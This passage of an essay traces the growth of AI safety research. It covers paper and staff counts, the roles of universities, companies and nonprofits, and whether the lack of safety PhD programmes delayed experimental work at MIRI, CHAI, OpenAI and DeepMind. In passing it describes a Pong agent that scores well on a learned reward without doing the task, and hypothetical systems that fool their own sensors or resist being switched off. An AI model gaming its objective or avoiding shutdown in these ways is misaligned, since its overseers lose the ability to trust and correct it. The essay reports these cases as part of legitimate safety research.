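|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, but safety's share of papers still rose about 25-fold in seven years. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, far faster than any doctoral programme could have expanded.

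Only 9 papers from 2019 qualified, compared with 92 in the bibliography, mainly because the bibliography included preprints and papers from every other conference and journal. The classifier also had to separate safety from neighbouring subjects such as truthfulness and fairness, and the boundary is unclear. The trend is more reliable than the count for any one year, because the same model applied the same rules throughout.

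By this count, experiments on trained systems have largely replaced the mathematics that MIRI pursued. Of the safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, 457 on alignment training methods, and only 27 on agent foundations, MIRI's old speciality. The comparison is a little unfair to MIRI, because conferences like these were never the natural place for its work.

The same project searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 (56%) and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available (16%). The share fell although the number of linked papers rose thirtyfold. The search will have missed some connections, such as a mentor thanked in an appendix. Even if it missed half of the linked papers, more than two thirds of the 2026 papers would have come from people with no link to a listed body.

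MATS led the list of organisations behind the papers, with 48, followed by Mila in Montreal with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The classifier credited papers to Mila more readily than to the companies, so Mila's rank relative to them means little. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, more than any other organisation on the list. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about one safety paper in twenty, while the next largest philanthropic funder appeared in 10.

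Universities publish more safety papers than the leading companies, but researchers cite the companies' work more. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It counted 795 university papers on safety and reliability and 383 from companies. With credit divided among co-authors, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Citations partly reflect fame and access to well-known models, so they do not establish whose research was better. The comparison also leaves out Montreal, Oxford and Cambridge.

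The field looks much larger under a broad definition of AI safety. ETO tracks research on emerging technologies, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. The classification of conference papers found 215 from 2019 to 2023. ETO searched a far larger collection of publications and tried to include everything "in the ballpark" of safety. Most of what it found probably had little to do with losing control of advanced AI.

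### How many people

Sebastian Farquhar estimated that MIRI and the three main company laboratories had between 11 and 14 technical safety researchers at the end of 2016. Safety organisations had about 600 full-time-equivalent technical staff, up from about 300 in 2022, according to an estimate from September 2025. The same estimate gave a figure of about 500, up from 100, for non-technical staff, who work on subjects such as policy and advocacy.

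The person who made the estimate found organisations with an AI search tool, then visited their websites and judged how many people worked on safety. The technical list has some obvious faults. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and dates the founding of David Krueger's Cambridge group to 2016, when he was still a student in Montreal. These mistakes affect the exact total and the growth curve more than the general picture.

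University groups account for roughly 125 of the 620 technical staff listed as active, about a fifth. The true number is almost certainly higher. The list includes 10 people at CHAI, although CHAI's website showed 20 doctoral students a year later. An academic who works on technical safety complained that the list covers only people at organisations known for safety and misses many others who do the same work without the label, a weakness Steinhardt also found in the bibliography. The list overcounted some policy staff. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of transformative AI.

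The growth from a dozen or so people to several hundred is too large for these errors to explain. Doctoral programmes founded for AI safety could not have supplied most of the new people. CHAI had produced fewer than 20 graduates, some of whom work on other things.

### Universities, companies and nonprofits

Universities no longer lack students who want to work on AI safety. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer in December 2025 that it was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". Demand for advisers has pushed some professors into fields such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a network produce its output.

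Universities now lack money and access. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave said academic computer science is not built to support work on that scale. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to begin a five-year degree, and not much more reason to spend months on a conference paper. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI to work at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described how such a person might feel: "We can't be standing around writing." But if they skip the degree and the forecast is wrong, the field will have one fewer well-trained researcher.

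Access is a weaker argument for some kinds of work than for others. It varies within companies, as Transformer notes, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. A student can study many safety problems on models that anyone can download. Outsiders have a harder time studying how a company trains its newest model or how people use it. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers structured access to records of how their systems behave in use. They found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

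Company researchers give up some of their freedom to publish in exchange for access, whereas a doctoral student can usually publish an awkward result. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about appearances, and researchers began to avoid projects they might not be able to publish. This is one person's account, but the incentive is easy to understand.

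Nonprofits can avoid commercial pressure and slow academic procedures, but many depend on the same few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. The researchers it supports often know one another, and the same circle funds several of the programmes that train newcomers. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't take part in the main conferences. Reviewers found much the same fault in one of MIRI's papers in 2016.

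Some readers thought this picture was out of date. One replied to Transformer that most MATS participants now publish at a main conference. The best available figures fall slightly short of a majority. According to MATS, 75% of the 36 people who stayed on after the early 2024 programme had published in some form, and a conference had accepted work from 57% of those, or about 43% of the group. Later groups may have done better. The reader's view is better supported for the field as a whole, since most safety papers at the large conferences now come from people with no known tie to the field's founding organisations.

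The sharpest dispute in 2026 is about whether safety researchers should work at the leading companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much.

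On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published an appeal to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asked those who put safety first to leave the leading companies, arguing that safety work there was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. He admitted that he had long played down the danger because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

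Bengio also accepted that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, and called this a real reason to stay. So the disagreement is partly about what those resources achieve. A researcher who can fix a fault in a widely used model may prevent more harm inside the company than outside. But if the same work mainly helps the company release a stronger model sooner, staying could make things worse.

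Bengio invited people to join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He did not suggest going back to universities, although he had spent decades training students in one. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, about 36 times CHAI's first grant. LawZero can use that money to hire researchers who are already trained, but Bengio wrote that it and similar groups lacked time and people.

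## Did the missing pipeline delay experimental research?

Safety researchers began running experiments on trained systems in earnest around 2016. The strong form of the claim is that they would have started sooner if AI safety had had its own doctoral programmes. If so, we would expect the first experiments to have been hard to staff without such programmes, and experiments to have increased as the programmes' students arrived. We would also expect a safety group surrounded by machine learning students to have turned to experiments quickly, and MIRI, the largest technical group at the time, to have wanted experimenters but failed to get them.

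### The people behind the first papers

Two papers did much to start the empirical turn. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described problems that researchers could test on existing systems. Announcing it for Google, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most previous discussion of AI risks "very hypothetical and speculative". A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained deep learning systems on people's judgements of which behaviour looked better. Ten people wrote the two papers:

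| Researcher | Paper | Employer or university | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Both | Google Brain, then OpenAI | PhD in physics, Princeton |
| Paul Christiano | Both | Berkeley, then OpenAI | PhD in theoretical computer science, Berkeley |
| Chris Olah | 2016 | Google Brain | No degree; internship at Google Brain |
| Jacob Steinhardt | 2016 | Stanford | PhD in machine learning, Stanford |
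| John Schulman | 2016 | OpenAI | PhD in computer science, Berkeley |
| Dan Mané | 2016 | Google Brain | Software engineer |
| Jan Leike | 2017 | DeepMind | PhD in learning theory, Australian National University |
| Tom Brown | 2017 | None listed | Master's degree in engineering, MIT |
| Miljan Martic | 2017 | DeepMind | Research engineer |
| Shane Legg | 2017 | DeepMind | PhD in the theory of machine intelligence, Lugano |

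At least six of the ten had a doctorate or were working on one. None came from a programme founded to train safety researchers, although Leike and Legg had studied under Marcus Hutter, whose group came closest to being one. Schulman had worked on robotics and reinforcement learning, according to Stanford HAI's *John Schulman*, and was the lead author of one of the two learning algorithms used in the 2017 experiment. So an ordinary doctorate had supplied one of the algorithms as well as some of the researchers.

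Others learned machine learning outside universities. 80,000 Hours reports that Olah did independent research before Google hired him. Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025) calls Brown a self-taught engineer. "Self-taught" probably refers to machine learning, because The Org's *Tom Brown* lists an MIT degree in computer science and brain science. Brown had also run a start-up, and in 2015 he attended the Center for Applied Rationality, which had taken over MIRI's training work.

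The 2016 paper was mostly a list of problems and possible approaches, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot's only goal is to move a box, it may knock over a vase. One simple remedy is to penalise any change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better method might compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. This is still tricky, because doing nothing isn't safe for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

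They also suggested experiments, such as training a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and getting it to judge accurately how likely it was to be wrong about noisy or accented speech. Existing recognisers were usually overconfident on such speech. A doctoral student in speech recognition could have started on this without having thought about superintelligence.

### The experiment on human preferences

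In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward, the score that the system learns to increase. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one, but people can recognise good behaviour when they see it. Christiano and colleagues had a neural network learn the reward from people's judgements. Three processes ran at the same time:

- the system acted in a game or simulation and learned to earn as much predicted reward as it could;
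- a person watched pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair;
- a second network, the reward predictor, adjusted its predictions to fit the person's choices.

Suppose the predictor gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂. The estimated probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the estimated chance that the person chooses clip 1 is about 73%. People make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the estimate to about 71%. If the person chooses clip 2, training lowers the predicted reward for clip 1 and raises it for clip 2. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the odds that one will beat the other.

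To save people's time, the researchers trained three predictors and asked about the clips on which the three disagreed most. This helped on some tasks, but on others it worked worse than choosing clips at random.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Usually close to training on the real score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most; better than ordinary training on the driving game Enduro; stuck on the first level of Qbert |
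| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright, after less than an hour of human time |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Success after less than an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Success much of the time, with confusion when the background changed |

The last three tasks are the most interesting for safety because they had no ready-made score. But the researchers rated those clips themselves, while contractors did most of the rating for the standard tasks. The standard results with human ratings also came from a single training run per task, while the comparison results were averaged over three or five runs. Adam Gleave complained that safety researchers without doctorates or close mentoring left out repetitions, but this team also left some out, even though several of its members had doctorates.

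The team was careful in other ways, comparing human raters with a program that always gave the correct answer and removing parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In one of these tests, it collected ratings only at the start of training. The system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. This was a small example of an AI system doing well on a learned score while failing to do the task as intended.

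The experiment was also cheap. An Atari run took about a day on one GPU and cost about $25, plus about $36 for five hours of rating at the US minimum wage. The $5,000 that MIRI budgeted for one workshop in 2013 would have paid for about 80 such runs, but MIRI would also have needed someone who could work out why the first few had failed.

The method became very influential. Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that the 2017 paper contained the first version of it that resembled how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

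Ordinary doctorates and company jobs were therefore enough to produce these two papers, but perhaps barely enough. Christiano and Amodei worked on both, and a field that relies on so few people can lose years if one of them chooses another career. Some of the support also came from people worried about AI risk. An FLI grant helped pay for Christiano's work on the 2016 paper, and Hutter's students had learned to think about very capable machines before they reached DeepMind. More students like these would probably have led to more experiments, and they could still have trained in ordinary departments.

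Companies also relied on universities when they hired people without doctorates. According to 80,000 Hours, Daniel Ziegler, who joined OpenAI after six weeks of preparation, had left a machine learning PhD at Stanford. Catherine Olsson left a PhD in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain. These careers are good evidence that researchers didn't need to finish a doctorate, but weaker evidence that the field could have managed without doctoral programmes.

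### The dates

The new programmes cannot have started the shift to experimental research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared two months before CHAI opened, and Christiano and colleagues published their experiment the year before Open Philanthropy chose its first PhD fellows. The first students to start at CHAI after its launch did not finish until 2022.

They also don't explain its later growth very well. The number of safety papers jumped between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made capable language models widely available. Trained researchers can change subject within a year.

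These dates do not rule out a delay caused by the lack of students, because something else could have ended that delay before the new students arrived. AI safety might still have started experiments sooner if it had doctoral students in 2012.

The available tools limit how much sooner Christiano and colleagues could have run their experiment. The experiment used a physics simulator from 2012, a collection of Atari games from 2013, and learning algorithms from 2015 and 2016. DeepMind already had a system that could learn Atari games in 2013, so a well-prepared group might have tried something similar in 2014 or 2015. On this rough estimate, the missing students could have delayed this experiment by two or three years.

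Other experiments were possible sooner. Deep networks were good at recognising images by 2012, and anyone who had trained one could test how it behaved on unfamiliar pictures. Researchers in universities and companies began looking for weaknesses in this behaviour before 2016. They mostly did not connect this work with loss of control over AI, so a group of safety students could have made the connection earlier, even without inventing any of the methods.

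### Machine learning students at CHAI

CHAI had machine learning students around it from the start, but its early work was mostly theory, such as the off-switch game. Deep learning experiments became prominent there only in 2019. OpenAI and DeepMind published their joint experiment less than a year after CHAI opened.

David Krueger's laboratory in Montreal is another awkward case, because a student there could learn to run experiments and still have nobody to suggest or help design a safety experiment.

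CHAI's three-year slow start is partly consistent with the claim, since new doctoral students might need about that long to begin publishing substantial experiments, and some of CHAI's best-known experiments came from students. CHAI and MIRI both started projects on learning systems in 2016, when both were better known for theory and MIRI's budget was larger than the annual funding from CHAI's first grant. CHAI moved on to deep learning experiments, while MIRI's project stalled within about a year. New students may have helped CHAI change direction, because they brought their own interests and CHAI let them choose their research.

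But CHAI also had professors who knew how to run experiments, and the comparison cannot separate their influence from the students'. Even if MIRI had been able to award degrees, admitting a few doctoral students would not have given it such professors.

CHAI's theory was also useful to experimenters, so the time CHAI spent on it was not simply lost to experimental research. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game in which a robot has to work out what a human wants. In their version, the human can communicate only by choosing between clips.

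### Whether MIRI wanted experimenters

In October 2013, Holden Karnofsky brought Steinhardt and Amodei to a meeting with MIRI because all three had doubts about its strategy. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, shows that MIRI had considered machine learning and decided to start elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, thought the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow methods, but he did not want to build it that way. He thought advanced AI, like autopilot software and unlike ordinary software, would need to be designed from the beginning to provide guarantees about what it would do.

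Yudkowsky was willing to use machine learning for some components of a safe AI, such as a vision system based on well-understood statistical learning. He was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a powerful AI that already existed. He also doubted that statistical testing could establish even a 90% chance that a superintelligence would behave well. Tests show how a system behaves under conditions similar to those tested, and a superintelligence would be operating under very different ones.

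Steinhardt disagreed that safety had to be designed in from the start. He thought researchers could add it later with more technical work, while designing it in would require much more outreach to the people making AI. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei asked why a vision system that nobody fully understood would make the whole AI dangerous, since a capable AI could learn the limits of its own components.

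MIRI had contact with people who understood machine learning. Two of them took part in the discussion, and less than three years later they co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four others. The disagreement was about which research would help. Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to achieve as much as they did, and MIRI's staff later said they had looked for alternatives because they thought deep learning systems were too hard to align. They therefore had little reason to recruit people to experiment on such systems.

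### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI shifted part of its research toward machine learning in 2016. Around March, Jessica Taylor began to think that safety researchers should spend more time on the subject. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half its research team, would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. They would study what would happen if something like existing machine learning produced human-level AI.

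The agenda paper, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, covered eight problems. Several were close to those that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with their cleaning robot:

| Problem | MIRI's example | Cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A system building a house for a homeless family destroys nearby houses for materials | Knocks over a vase |
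| Misleading sensors | A system told to put a strawberry in a room tricks its own sensors instead | Disables its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Costly supervision | A system writes a story, and a reader cannot easily tell whether it is plagiarised | Cannot ask people about every object it might throw away |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A classifier has seen tanks only on cloudy days and then sees one in sunshine | Uses habits from an office in a factory, where they are dangerous |

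The other four problems were how to make a system imitate people safely, how to keep it from making bizarre examples of a familiar thing (such as a tiny burrito), how to keep it from pursuing a goal too hard, and how to remove its incentives to seek resources or avoid being switched off.

The similarity arose because Christiano and Yudkowsky had suggested many of the early ideas, and MIRI had discussed them with Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt. But Amodei and colleagues planned to run experiments on current systems, while MIRI planned to develop formal models and theoretical tools for much more capable ones. For the tank problem, MIRI hoped to find statistical limits on how often a classifier would make a mistake or need to ask for help.

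In August, MIRI (2016) announced that it expected to spend about half its research effort on the new agenda. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Ryan Carey, a data scientist, were also working on it. But the same announcement advertised for a type theorist (a specialist in a branch of mathematical logic) and researchers with "strong mathematical intuitions". MIRI was shifting its research towards machine learning but still mostly recruiting mathematicians.

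The work went badly. MIRI classed most of it under "error tolerance" (how to limit the harm when designers make mistakes) and "value specification" (how to tell a system what to want). Nate Soares had predicted that both areas would score 3 in 2016, on a scale from 1 for limited progress to 5 for sizable progress. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives the actual scores as 1 and 2, and Soares predicted only 1 in each for 2017. Logical uncertainty, part of MIRI's older agenda, scored 5 in 2016. Soares was scoring his own organisation, but he had little reason to make the new agenda look worse than it was.

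In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), Taylor attributed the failure mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Taylor had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong idea of how to solve them. Work with Carey on the tank problem had produced some concrete ideas, but in hindsight it looked like a dead end.

Taylor also had a strong preference for theory, and the problems turned out to be poorly suited to theory alone. It was often unclear what mathematical statement would count as a solution. Taylor mostly worked on other things, including logical induction and the reasons Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. Taylor thought this was mostly the right decision, but admitted that it made the official account of the agenda somewhat misleading.

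The agenda soon lost its leader. Bensinger's *June 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to Taylor's explanation, and a month later MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Taylor and LaVictoire had left. MIRI had hired four other researchers, and its priorities had shifted again. By the end of the year, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) placed most of the agenda under "robust delegation", the general problem of handing a task to an agent one can trust. MIRI's staff still returned to the problems occasionally, but mostly considered them too difficult to deserve much time.

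Taylor's account is the best evidence from MIRI for this claim. Theory alone did not solve the problems, and the person leading the work preferred theory. An experienced experimenter might have built a small version of one problem and learned from it, as Christiano and colleagues did with human preferences at about the same time. Open Philanthropy had singled out Taylor's hands-on machine learning experience, and when Taylor turned to other work, MIRI had no obvious replacement.

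By 2017, MIRI was hiring software engineers, whom it had lacked, to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning, partly because its staff now thought human-level AI might arrive sooner. But having engineers was not enough to make MIRI study ordinary deep learning systems. It put much of its effort into looking for an alternative to the way neural networks learn, and in 2020 Soares judged that this push had largely failed.

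### Three causal stories

The shortage of students could be connected to the delay in experimental research in at least three ways. The shortage of trained people may have caused the delay. A theoretical outlook may have caused both the shortage and the delay, because researchers who thought deep learning was the wrong subject would not plan experiments or look for people to run them. Or the shortage and the outlook may have reinforced each other.

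If a shortage of people with machine learning skills was the main cause of the delay, adding such people should have produced experiments fairly quickly. It did at OpenAI and DeepMind, but only slowly at CHAI. It did not when MIRI put Taylor and LaVictoire on its new agenda, although two people are a small sample. The shortage explains more at FHI, which wanted machine learning researchers and struggled to keep them.

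MIRI's theoretical outlook explains its lack of experiments better than the missing PhD pipeline does. MIRI set out its reasons for avoiding a machine learning approach in 2013, when deep learning was already improving quickly, and kept advertising for mathematicians after it had begun to change its mind. But MIRI's outlook cannot explain why so few university researchers took up safety experiments, since most of them had never accepted its arguments.

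The two causes could easily have strengthened each other. An organisation that publishes mathematics attracts mathematicians, who find it easier to make progress on mathematical problems than on experimental ones, while machine learning researchers see little in its work that they could contribute to. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. If so, MIRI contributed to its own shortage of researchers.

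This explanation seems the most plausible for the field as a whole, but it is hard to test because almost any mixture of missing people and theoretical interests would fit it. It would be more convincing with records of experimenters who wanted to join the early organisations but left because of the mathematics, or of experiments those organisations wanted to run but dropped for lack of staff.

Other causes could have slowed the experiments even if students had been plentiful:

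- Stigma discouraged open discussion, and Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, described researchers at White House events insisting that talks cover only short-term issues.
- Money was scarce, and *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* reports that even a relatively well-funded MIRI initially missed a fundraising target by $160,000.
- Computing power was probably a minor obstacle, at least for experiments as cheap as the one on human preferences.
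- Doubt about deep learning was common among AI researchers before 2012, so a safety group could reasonably have ignored it.
- Fear of speeding AI up led MIRI to keep some of its new research private in 2017.

### A small experimental group in 2010

A forum commenter raised the idea of a few safety researchers setting up a laboratory in 2010 to try to align more powerful versions of the best AI systems of the day, but saw a serious danger in it. Deep learning had not yet taken over, so the group would probably have chosen methods that looked outdated within a few years. By 2015 it might have been widely ridiculed, or too attached to its old methods to change. It could even have used up money and attention that a group working on deep learning would have needed.

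The same person worried about what might happen if the group succeeded too early. Eric Drexler had helped found nanotechnology, but when government money arrived, established scientists pushed Drexler aside and spent the money on ordinary materials science. If AI safety had become popular, AI researchers could have taken over the field in the same way and used its name for work they were already doing. Open Philanthropy later worried similarly about researchers who described their existing projects as AI safety.

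The history of learning from human preferences suggests that less of the work would have been wasted than this implies. Bradley Knox, who helped create the feedback method TAMER in 2009, finished a doctorate on the subject at the University of Texas in 2012. That year, Riad Akrour and colleagues published a method for learning from people's preferences between whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used the same basic approach in 2017.

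The technical details changed a lot. The earlier system worked on robots with four degrees of freedom, or on small artificial problems, and relied on features chosen by a programmer. The 2017 version handled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and learned Atari games from their images. It also had people compare short clips instead of whole attempts, which let them make about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as many hours. A laboratory that started in 2010 would have had to replace its algorithms, but it could have kept its research question, its experience with human raters and some of the basic design.

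A PhD pipeline might also have produced tests that stayed useful after its methods became outdated. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, appeared in 2009, before deep learning was the leading approach, and became famous in 2012 when a deep network did far better on it than other methods. AI safety had no comprehensive set of test environments until the end of 2017. An earlier set would have given machine learning students concrete problems to work on, even if some of the tests had turned out to measure the wrong thing.

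Such a laboratory would not have needed to train its first researchers from scratch, because university groups were already producing people like Knox, who knew how to teach machines through human feedback. The laboratory would still have needed to find these people, pay them and persuade them that advanced AI could be dangerous. That would have been hard in 2010, when the subject had little money or academic standing, and it is unclear how many would have agreed.

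If they had agreed, the laboratory might have tested deep learning systems on human preferences a couple of years before OpenAI and DeepMind did. It would also have had experienced staff when interest in safety began to grow. But the method Christiano and colleagues developed went on to help turn language models into popular products. An earlier version might also have led to those products sooner, in which case safety researchers would have had more experience but perhaps no more time to use it.
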